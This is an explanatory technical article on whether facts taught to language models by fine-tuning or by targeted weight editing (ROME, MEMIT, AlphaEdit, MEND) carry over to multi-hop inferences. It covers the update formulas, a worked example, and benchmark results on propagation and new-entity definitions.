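# How well language models draw inferences from facts taught by fine-tuning and by targeted editing

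## What does it mean for a taught fact to propagate?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns most of what it can state about the world from the very large body of text its developers train it on. It lacks information about events after that training, and some of what it learned is wrong. Training a new model is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to adjust an existing model to teach it a single fact or a few thousand. These methods are good at getting the model to state a taught fact, but much worse at getting the fact to change the model's answers to other questions that depend on it. A fact propagates when it changes those other answers.

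In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) test for propagation using texts about invented people. One of them, Adam Jacobson, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and lived in China after he retired. The researchers ask the model, "What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in?" To answer, the model must combine a fact from the text with one that almost any model already has. On questions of this kind, a small model scored 8.0% before any teaching and 12.0% after training on the texts. It scored 63.1% when the researchers put the text in front of the question instead of training the model on it.

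### What a model holds

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a long list of numbers, its weights, which the procedure uses to process text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training by next-token prediction means running the model over real text, comparing its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifting the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

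Training on "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." makes a model more likely to continue "Adam Jacobson was born in the" with "U.S." Training doesn't store the sentence as a separate record. The same weight changes may also affect how the model answers a question about the currency of Jacobson's country of birth, but the training objective doesn't require this.

Researchers keep track of the facts they teach a model by writing each one as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Adam Jacobson, country of birth, United States). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use this notation in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they prompt the model with the subject and relation and leave it to supply the object. The triple is only the researchers' notation, and how the network encodes the fact is one of the points in dispute.

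### Four tests of a taught fact

The easiest test is repetition, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Adam Jacobson was born in". A paraphrase test asks for the same fact in different words, for instance "Which country is Adam Jacobson's birthplace in?" A model can pass the first test and fail the second. Meng and colleagues trained a single layer of GPT-2 XL on altered facts, with a limit on how far the weights could move. The model then rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 99.1% of cases with the original wording and in 48.7% with a rephrased one.

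The currency question tests inference, or propagation, because its answer follows from the taught fact without merely restating it. The inference need not be logically certain. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, include everyday expectations, such as that people watch a television show and do not eat it. Similarly, a model that has learned where Jacobson was born should treat it as likely that he grew up speaking English.

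Specificity, also called locality, is the extent to which answers that should not change stay the same. The model should not start giving the United States as other people's birthplace, and it should still name the currency of South Korea correctly. A model can have a high repetition score even when training has seriously damaged its specificity. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-J, a larger model, got a perfect repetition score after training on altered facts without the limit on weight changes, but it answered nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects incorrectly.

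Early work on changing facts in models mostly tested whether a model could repeat the new fact, give it when the question was reworded, and leave unrelated facts unchanged. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that these tests were not enough, because a model can pass all three and still contradict the new fact when asked about it indirectly. The problem persists. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models recall new facts well but use them poorly in reasoning questions, both after ordinary further training and after methods that alter selected weights.

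### Two-hop questions and the entity in the middle

The currency question is a two-hop question because it chains (Adam Jacobson, country of birth, United States) to (United States, currency, dollar). The United States is the bridge entity, the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. The question describes it as "the country that Adam Jacobson was born in" without naming it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat this structure as the simplest case in which a model has to combine two stored facts.

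A model can answer such a question in two ways. It can use chain-of-thought, writing out first that Jacobson was born in the United States and then that Americans pay in dollars. This turns one two-hop question into two easy ones, because the bridge entity is now in the text. Or it can use latent reasoning, answering at once, so that any combining of the facts has to happen inside the network. Tests that allow chain-of-thought measure a different ability from tests that forbid it, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

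Questions also differ in whether their answer appears word for word in the teaching text, and this distinction matters at least as much for interpreting the published scores. The currency question is non-verbatim because the word "dollar" appears nowhere in the text about Jacobson. Suppose the model has also learned that Jacobson founded a firm called Harlow Tools. The question "In which country was the founder of Harlow Tools born?" also has two hops, but it is verbatim because its answer, "U.S.", is in the teaching text. A model that has only become more likely to output "U.S." in contexts related to Jacobson will often get it right.

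Liu and colleagues separated verbatim from non-verbatim questions in a benchmark that had mixed them. Further training on the sentence stating the fact raised a small Llama model's score on verbatim questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but its score on non-verbatim questions fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. An average over the whole set would have suggested a good deal of propagation, even though nearly all of the gain came from the model repeating a trained word.

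### New entities and changed facts

Jacobson is invented, so a model has learned nothing about him before the lesson, and the new fact replaces nothing. If the model had already learned that he was born in the United States, a correction that moved his birth to Japan would also have to change its answer about his native country's currency from "dollar" to "yen". Its answers about that country's capital and head of state would have to change too, but his retirement in China would stay the same. Cohen and colleagues call adding a fact "injection" and altering one "modification", and they define the ripple effect of an edit as all the triples that the model must add, alter or delete to match it. Whether an edit is an injection or a modification depends on what the model had learned beforehand.

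*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds its tests on changes of this sort. If a model is taught that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, its answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse must change as well, though nobody has taught it anything about spouses. Onoe and colleagues deliberately left changed facts out of their study because the consequences can become unmanageable. For example, when an organisation changes its name, every entity related to it may be affected.

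Results for new entities do not automatically apply to changed facts, or vice versa, because the errors can differ. A model that answers wrongly about a new entity is usually guessing, but after a fact is changed, the model may have kept the old answer and still give it confidently.

### The methods and a yardstick for them

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, here on text that states the fact. It is usually called continued pretraining when the text is plain documents and the model learns to predict every token. Context distillation trains a model so that its predictions without the text in its prompt match those it makes with the text there. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the problem. Targeted editing changes selected weights to alter one stated fact, either with a formula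 (ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are the main examples) or with a trained helper network (MEND).

A raw score after any of these is hard to interpret. A model that fails the currency question may not have learned the fact, or it may be unable to make the inference under any conditions. The in-context baseline, in which the unchanged model is given the new fact in its prompt, helps to distinguish these cases. This is the condition in which the small model scored 63.1%. Onoe and colleagues use it to show what gains are achievable from a given text. It does not fully solve the updating problem, because the model itself learns nothing and needs the text in its prompt for every question.

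A method's share of the in-context gain puts its result on this scale:

share = (score after the update − score before) ÷ (score with the fact in the prompt − score before)

In an invented example, a model answers 10% of currency questions correctly before it is given a text about Jacobson, 60% with the text in its prompt, and 25% after fine-tuning on it. The prompt result suggests that a gain of 50 points seems possible, and fine-tuning achieves 15 of them, or 30%. The shares in Liu and colleagues' actual results are lower. The prompt gained 55.1 points, while continued pretraining gained 4.0, about 7% of that, and MEMIT gained 8.0, about 15%.

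The ratio is negative when an update makes the model worse, and unstable when the prompt helps little, because the divisor is then close to zero. A small divisor can occur with small models. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found that the smallest models they tried struggled to infer the consequences of a news item even with the item in the prompt. They also found that fine-tuning on an item sometimes made a model worse at using that item in its prompt, which is a good reason to measure the baseline on the model before any update.

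A taught model can score higher than one given the fact in its prompt, so a method's share of that baseline can exceed 100%. On the verbatim questions above, continued pretraining reached 76.0%, while putting the fact in the prompt gave only 36.7%. PropMEND, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, trains a helper network on propagation questions. It reached 64.0% on the Jacobson-style questions, just above the prompt's 63.1%, and 98.5% with a larger network and more training cases. But those questions involved entities and relations from the helper network's own training. When both were unfamiliar, the larger version reached 17.8%, against 51.9% for the prompt. A share of 100% also does not mean every answer was right, since the small model missed more than a third of the Jacobson-style questions even with the fact in its prompt.

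### Two explanations for the failure

There are two main possible explanations for why a model can answer questions about where Jacobson was born and what currency Americans use, but fail to combine the two facts.

According to the writing explanation, the model can combine facts, but the teaching method puts the new fact into the weights in the wrong form. Zhong and colleagues suspected this in 2023, when they described editing methods as "hard coding" facts through local changes to the weights. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a specific mechanism. Fine-tuning teaches the model to say the word "U.S.", and its effect is mostly near the output. The step from country to currency starts earlier, in the middle layers. It needs a representation of the United States as an entity at the point where the question describes Jacobson's native country, and fine-tuning never puts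 one there.

The storage explanation attributes the failure to how models store and retrieve knowledge in general. In one version, a model may store the answer to a compound question as a separate memory and never work it out from its parts. Yang and colleagues point out that changing the underlying facts could then never be enough, since the compound answer does not depend on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer another version, based on small networks they trained from scratch on artificial facts. When such a network learns a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer, so its upper layers learn only to turn that answer into output. The upper layers don't learn to look up a further fact about an entity, which the second hop requires.

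If the writing explanation is right, a model should be able to combine facts from ordinary training on the same kinds of question where it fails to combine taught facts. Writing the fact differently, or inserting the correct representation of the bridge entity by hand, should then repair the inference without any practice in reasoning. If the storage explanation is right, facts from ordinary training should show the same weakness wherever the model has not practiced combining them during training. Training on combinations, changing the network design, or letting the model write out its steps would then help, but a better sentence or editing formula would not help much.

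The two accounts also disagree about the order of the hops. In the currency question, the new fact comes first and a familiar one second. Zhang and colleagues' networks eventually learned to handle that order, provided that the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but they never learned the reverse. On Shi's account, the currency question is hard, and the question about the founder of Harlow Tools is easy because its answer is the word that fine-tuning trained. Comparing the two questions is an imperfect test of the accounts. A model can answer the founder question by repeating the trained word without chaining the facts, and the artificial networks learned to use a new fact as the first hop only late in training, so a short fine-tuning run might end before a model learns to do so.

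Some evidence already rules out the extreme positions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models which had learned two invented facts separately by fine-tuning, and could recall both perfectly, combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. But *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with no written steps, answered 60% of two-hop questions about facts from its ordinary training. Each explanation may therefore cover part of the shortfall. Bad writing of facts into the model could account for the gap between taught facts and ordinarily learned ones, and storage could account for the 40% that Gemini 3 Pro still got wrong.

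## How do fine-tuning and targeted editing change the weights?

How each method changes the weights may help explain why taught facts fail to propagate. The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The weights of both parts form matrices. The methods differ in which matrices they change and how they calculate the changes.

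### Fine-tuning and its variants

For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the standard fine-tuning loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gives each token in the text, given the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model gives the whole text a high probability. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

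The fine-tuning loss sums over every token, so training on "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." also makes "born" more likely after "Adam Jacobson was". Many editing experiments count only the loss on the answer, −log p_θ("U.S." | "Adam Jacobson was born in the"). Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, compared the two losses by teaching GPT-J 10,000 facts at once. On zsRE, a question-answering set, switching to the answer-only loss raised accuracy on unrelated facts from 21.4% to 32.9%. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, it raised success on the taught statements from 79.6% to 97.1% but did not improve results for neighbouring subjects.

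Extra training sentences improved CounterFact results more. Adding copies of each statement with random words in front raised success on rephrased prompts from 62.1% to 92.5%, and adding unedited facts then raised success on neighbouring subjects from 38.0% to 72.0%. The full recipe scored slightly higher than MEMIT on the combined measure, 86.5 to 85.8, but it made the model's free text repetitive until the researchers added a loss on Wikipedia articles. These additions help with wording and specificity, but none of them requires the model to infer anything from the taught fact.

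Experimenters also choose which weights may move, and how far. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, trained on changed facts under a limit:

minimise L(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

where θ₀ is the original weights and δ is the largest distance allowed. They got the most stable results when the limit applied to each weight separately. With a very small δ the model hardly learns the new facts, and with no limit its accuracy on other facts fell almost to zero. Training only the first or last block of layers worked better than training the whole network.

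Meng and colleagues' fine-tuning baselines follow this pattern, training one layer on the answer alone, with or without a limit on how much the weights can change. In GPT-2 XL, adding the limit raised success on neighbouring subjects from 40.4% to 70.3% but lowered success on rephrased prompts from 87.9% to below 50%.

Another common variant, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original matrix W and learns an addition BA, the product of two narrow matrices that together have far fewer numbers to train. Gangadhar and Stratos used it to save computation. When they repeated the CounterFact test on GPT-2 XL without LoRA, success on rephrased prompts rose from 86.5% to 91.2%.

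The order of training matters too. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in editing experiments, researchers usually trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next. Fine-tuning was substantially more effective with the normal practice of making repeated passes over mixed batches of facts.

"Fine-tuning" means different procedures in different papers. Zhong and colleagues train one layer, under a limit, to predict the new object. Liu and colleagues train all the weights on every token. Liu and colleagues also tried updating only layers 10 to 12 of their 16-layer Llama model, which cut the score on verbatim questions, which test repetition, from 76.0% to 41.8%. The score on non-verbatim questions, which test inference, changed very little and, at 9.7%, stayed close to the untouched model's.

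### Keys and values in a feed-forward layer

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all start from a particular reading of the feed-forward part. For one token, this part computes

k = σ(W_in h)

m = Wk

The matrix W_in turns the incoming vector, h, into a longer one, typically with four times as many numbers. The layer then applies a simple function, σ, to each number, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The second matrix, W, brings the vector back to its original length, and the layer adds the result, m, to the token's vector.

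*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that each hidden unit in this layer is a small memory, with a key that responds to some pattern in the preceding text and a value that represents the tokens likely to come next. The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer this way. Meng and colleagues instead call the whole vector k the key and the whole output Wk the value, so W is a single memory that returns roughly the right value for each of many keys. The editing formulas below use their definitions.

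Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name so that the model usually failed to give the right answer, and then restored one internal vector at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward outputs contributed much more to the recovery at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

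The tracing results are weaker evidence about where to edit than they first seem. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found no correlation between where tracing locates a fact and where edits succeed. An edit can apparently work at a layer that was not the main source of the old answer.

### ROME's update

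Before changing any weights, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes a key k for the subject and a value v for the new fact. It runs the model on the subject's name after each of about 50 short random prefixes and averages the vectors at the name's last token to get k. It then uses gradient descent to find v, an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't make the model treat a person as a city.

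The rest is linear algebra. ROME has to change W so that k gives v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values, and assume that W already minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error subject to W′k = v. The standard method for a constraint like this adds a vector of unknowns, Λ, called Lagrange multipliers. Setting the derivative to zero again gives

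W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ

Since C is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply both sides by k and use W′k = v. This gives v = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk, and because (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number,

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the value W produces now. C describes how the old keys are distributed. Nobody has a list of the keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

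The update is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank-one" means, and it can only move outputs along one direction. How far it moves them depends on the incoming key. For any other key q, the formula works out as

W′q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The number s measures how much q overlaps with the edited key. It is 1 when q is the edited key and 0 when the two do not overlap.

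### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and k = (1,0) and v = (0,2). Before the edit, W maps the key k to (1,0), so the gap v − Wk is (−1,2). Because (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1, Λ is also (−1,2). Adding Λkᵀ to W gives the edited matrix, with rows (0,0) and (2,1).

| Key | Overlap s | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
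| (1,0), the edited key | 1 | (1,0) | (0,2) |
| (0,1) | 0 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (0.8,0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8,0.6) | (0,2.2) |

The edited key now gives exactly the new value, and the key at right angles to it is unaffected. The third key, (0.8, 0.6), was not part of the edit, but its output changes a lot because it overlaps with the edited key. This change is helpful if the third key comes from a rephrased question about the same subject, but harmful if it comes from a different subject.

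Now suppose that an edit gives the United States an invented new currency, the crown. ROME takes the key from the words "United States". The question "What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in?" doesn't contain those words. The edit can affect the answer only if the model has produced a vector with an overlapping key somewhere in the question by the time it reaches the edited layer. Otherwise, the answer is likely to remain "dollar". An edit to Jacobson's birthplace has a different problem. His name is in the question, so the key should match fairly well, but ROME chose the value because it made the model output "U.S.". The search never checked whether later layers could use that value to find a currency. (Shi examines where the second hop reads its bridge entity by inserting that entity's own representation.)

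The example only illustrates the formula. In a real model, keys have thousands of numbers, C is not the identity, and many later layers process the output before the model answers.

He and colleagues compared the subject's key in an original prompt with its key in a rephrased one, using GPT-J and 500 cases from MQuAKE. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and 0.8 for the keys (1,0) and (0.8,0.6). The average fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. ROME edits at later layers were also less successful on rephrased questions.

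Their two-hop results also fit the example. When the edited fact was the second hop, so that the two-hop question described its subject without naming it, an edit at layer 5 gave 79.7% on direct questions about the fact and 3.9% on two-hop questions. When the edited fact was the first hop, the scores were 92.5% and 28.3%. Poor overlap between keys could explain the difference, but so could timing, which He and colleagues emphasise. The model may identify the bridge entity only after the edited layer, too late to look up the new fact there. For second-hop edits, moving the edit to layer 20 raised the two-hop score to 10.0%, even though the direct-question score dropped to 28.1%.

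ROME sometimes changes more than the trained word. After Meng and colleagues used it to edit GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field was medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. That claim was made up, but the edit had evidently affected other things the model generated about Curie. The model still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark does not teach it to name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, which requires a second edit.

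### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main mathematical difference is that ROME requires the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT treats errors on new facts as one more quantity to keep small. It minimises

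‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

where K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ hold the new ones. The solution is

W′ = W + RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

with R = V₁ − WK₁, the gaps for all the new facts. C₀ is an estimate of K₀K₀ᵀ from sample text, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. In the worked example, with C₀ as the identity, this formula goes only half way. The key (1,0) would give (0.5,1), the midpoint between its old output and the new value.

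MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds a layer 8 vector for the subject's last token that would make the model output the new object. It then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed in that vector, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. After 10,000 zsRE edits, GPT-J gave the taught answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% of the time with ROME applied one fact after another.

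AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, deals with the trade-off between new and old facts. It multiplies the change, Δ, by a matrix P that removes any part of it that would act on the old keys. If PK₀ = 0, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and every old key gives the same output as before. The changes that have no effect on K₀ form what mathematicians call its null space. With the old keys taken care of, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

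‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are K_p.

AlphaEdit needs directions that the old keys don't use. The worked example has none, because when C is the identity, the old keys cover both directions. P would then be zero, and no edit would be possible. If all the old keys lay along (0,1), AlphaEdit could change the output for (1,0) freely. In real models, the directions that AlphaEdit treats as unused are only nearly unused. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the old keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

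In the AlphaEdit paper's test of 2,000 CounterFact edits applied in sequence to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the taught statements and MEMIT scored 65.7%. On neighbouring subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, both well below the unedited model's 89.5%. Neither method's objective distinguishes old facts that should stay the same from old answers that should change with the edit. If a model stores the answer to a compound question as a separate memory, protecting old keys may help preserve the outdated answer.

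### MEND's helper network

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which trains a helper network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better weight update.

1. MEND takes a question and its new answer, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Boris Johnson", and computes the gradient of the answer-only loss without changing any weights. For one token and one matrix, this gradient is δuᵀ, where u is the vector going into the matrix and δ records how the loss would change with the matrix's output.
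2. The helper network takes u and δ and produces new vectors, ũ and δ̃. Working with two vectors avoids handling the whole gradient. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the helper takes in 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.
3. MEND subtracts αδ̃ũᵀ from the matrix, where α is a step size learned for each layer. If there are several tokens, it adds up their updates.

This is again a column multiplied by a row, or a sum of such products, so its direct effect on another input depends on the overlap between that input and ũ. The same is true of a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, except that the overlap is with u. Overlap therefore matters for all of these methods, but full fine-tuning changes many matrices over many steps, so its total effect is much harder to predict.

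The helper network learns what to do with gradients from a set of practice edits. In each round of training, MEND makes an edit and then tests the edited model with an outer loss:

L_outer = −c log p_edited(y′ | x′) + KL(p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc))

The first term is small when the edited model gives the right answer, y′, to a rephrased question, x′. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions on an unrelated input, x_loc. It calculates that change using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Mitchell and colleagues set the weight c to 0.1. Training adjusts only the helper network, so the original model stays the same until someone makes a real edit.

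MEND's outer loss rewards edits that carry over to paraphrases and leave unrelated inputs unaffected, and MEND does better than fine-tuning on both. On a text-generation test with GPT-J, its edits succeeded 88% of the time, against 80% for fine-tuning, and did less damage to the model's other predictions. But the unrelated inputs are chosen at random, so they rarely test closely related facts. In one example from Mitchell and colleagues, an edit naming Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico also made the model name him as vice president. The outer loss also contains no questions whose answers follow from the new fact, and PropMEND adds them.

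### What each method receives and optimises

| Method | What it receives | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all tokens | A text stating the fact | The probability of every token in the text |
| Fine-tuning on the answer | A prompt and the new answer | The probability of the answer, sometimes with a limit on weight changes |
| ROME | A subject, a prompt, the new object and a sample of ordinary text | First, a value that produces the object; then the smallest error on old keys, with the new key matched exactly |
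| MEMIT | Many such facts and a sample of ordinary text | Vectors that produce the objects; then the combined error on old and new keys |
| AlphaEdit | The same as MEMIT, with earlier edits if there are any | The error on new keys, using only changes that barely affect old ones |
| MEND | Practice edits with paraphrases and unrelated inputs; then one question and answer per edit | The edited model's answers to paraphrases and the stability of its other predictions |

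None of these objectives includes the consequences of a taught fact, such as the currency of Jacobson's native country, unless the training text states them. A model taught by any method in the table may still learn such consequences, but only as a by-product of making the taught statement more likely.

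## Can a model reason about a new entity after training on its definition?

In 2023, Onoe and colleagues tested whether language models can draw inferences about a new entity after training on its definition. They chose entities that were new to the models, such as a television series or a wildfire from 2020. They trained a model on one sentence defining the entity, then checked whether its predictions improved in other sentences about it. Training helped a good deal when the right answer was a word from the definition. It helped very little on realistic sentences, where the answer was usually not in the definition. Putting the definition in the prompt helped much more on those sentences.

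### The task and the three test sets

Each example has an entity, a definition, a probe sentence with a gap, and the correct answer. One definition describes *Dracula* as a drama horror television serial. The probe is "Dracula makes me feel ___" and the answer is "scared". The researchers update the model using only the name and the definition, then give it the probe without the definition and record the probability it assigns to the answer. They fine-tune the original model separately for each example, so it never has to learn two definitions at once. Because they score the missing words directly, the model has to make any inference without writing out its reasoning.

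The *Dracula* example comes from Entity Inferences, a test set that the researchers wrote themselves. It covers television shows, natural disasters and invented people, and each probe has 6 to 12 possible answers. Some probes ask for something the definition states, such as a show's genre, while others, like the *Dracula* probe, need common sense. The researchers designed all of them to be easy for anyone who has read the definition.

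ECBD uses real sentences from Wikipedia. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), using start dates from Wikidata, a public database, to find recent entities. The first sentence of an entity's Wikipedia article serves as its definition, and the probes come from later paragraphs. The gap in each probe follows the entity's name and starts within ten words of it, so the missing words are more likely to concern the entity.

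The 2023 study used ECBD entities dated between January 2020 and September 2021. One is Brexit, defined as the UK's withdrawal from the EU. The probe includes "Brexit and the end of ___", and the missing words are "free movement". The definition makes that answer easier to guess, though not certain. The UK left in January 2020, but people had been writing about Brexit for years before then, so an entity's start date is an imperfect guide to what a model has seen.

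ECBD-Easy contains only probes whose missing words appear in the definition. For example, the definition of the Mangum Fire places it in Arizona, and "Arizona" is the missing word in a sentence about the fire spreading towards Mangum Springs.

| Test set | Probes | Entities | Probes with the answer in the definition | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Inferences | 170 | 85 | 92 | Accuracy |
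| ECBD | 1,000 | 208 | 29 | Perplexity |
| ECBD-Easy | 152 | 74 | 152 | Perplexity |

### What perplexity measures

On Entity Inferences, a model gets a probe right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. ECBD has no list of options, so the researchers measured perplexity instead. For missing tokens y₁ to yₙ and a surrounding text x,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

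Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. Suppose the answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.025. The geometric mean is 0.05, so the perplexity is 20, the same as if each token had been one of 20 equally likely options. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1.

Perplexity can measure improvement in a model's guess even when the model couldn't be expected to get the answer exactly right, which suits probes like the one about Brexit. But perplexities can't be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. T5, one of the models in the study, also uses the words after the gap, while the others use only the words before it. So the useful comparison is between the same model's scores before and after an update.

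The missing words seem to depend on the entities. When Onoe and colleagues (2022) replaced the names of well-known entities with "the entity", T5's median perplexity on the missing words rose by 32.2%.

### Training on the definition against putting it in the prompt

Onoe and colleagues tested GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights), T5-large (770 million) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). They fine-tuned either all the weights or only the last layer. They also edited GPT-Neo and T5-large with MEND, and GPT-2 XL with ROME. For comparison, they put either the new entity's definition or a randomly chosen entity's definition in the prompt. GPT-Neo's results were as follows.

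| Condition | Entity Inferences, accuracy | ECBD, perplexity | ECBD-Easy, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 34.1% | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 57.7% | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 48.8% | 38.7 | 19.6 |
| MEND | 41.8% | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Right definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Random definition in the prompt | 27.7% | 55.1 | 35.7 |

Full fine-tuning achieved 91% of the gain from putting the definition in the prompt on Entity Inferences, 12% on ECBD and 50% on ECBD-Easy. Putting random definitions in the prompt made GPT-Neo worse on all three sets, so the gain from the right definition didn't come just from the extra text.

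The 50% on ECBD-Easy is a generous figure. Training minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and on that scale fine-tuning achieved about 29% of the prompt's improvement on ECBD-Easy and 10% on ECBD. On ECBD-Easy, where the training sentence contained the answer, the untouched model gave a typical correct token a probability of about 5%. Gentle training on that one sentence raised this to about 8%, while the prompt raised it to about 31%.

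On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning came within 2.3 points of the prompt, or four answers out of 170, but it also cut accuracy on probes about other, similar entities from 34.1% to 18.3%. This is likely because training on the *Dracula* definition makes horror-related words more probable whatever the subject, which would help with "Dracula makes me feel ___" and hurt on a probe about a comedy. If so, some of the fine-tuned model's 57.7% accuracy comes from a general shift in word choice rather than from learning about *Dracula* in particular.

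MEND achieved 47% of the in-context gain on ECBD-Easy, almost as much as fine-tuning, but it made the model clearly worse on ECBD. Onoe and colleagues had trained MEND's helper network on ordinary Wikipedia text, with generated text as the new output, so the network was not trained to use a definition to predict a different sentence.

Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ECBD from 42.8 to 39.4, about 21% of the gain from putting the definition in the prompt. T5's perplexity stayed at 17.0 after fine-tuning but fell to 12.4 with the definition in the prompt. T5 learns by filling in short gaps, and the researchers chose the gaps in each definition at random, so its training may have missed the words that mattered. On ECBD-Easy, a random definition in the prompt helped T5 exactly as much as the right one, so T5's prompt results there are not a useful comparison for fine-tuning.

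### ROME and the shape of a definition

On Entity Inferences, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 32.9% to 54.3%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 62.9% and putting the definition in the prompt raised it to 64.1%. (The published table lists ROME's gain as 23.5 points, but the raw accuracies differ by 21.4.) ROME did less damage than fine-tuning to accuracy on probes about other entities, which was 29.9% after ROME and 24.1% after fine-tuning.

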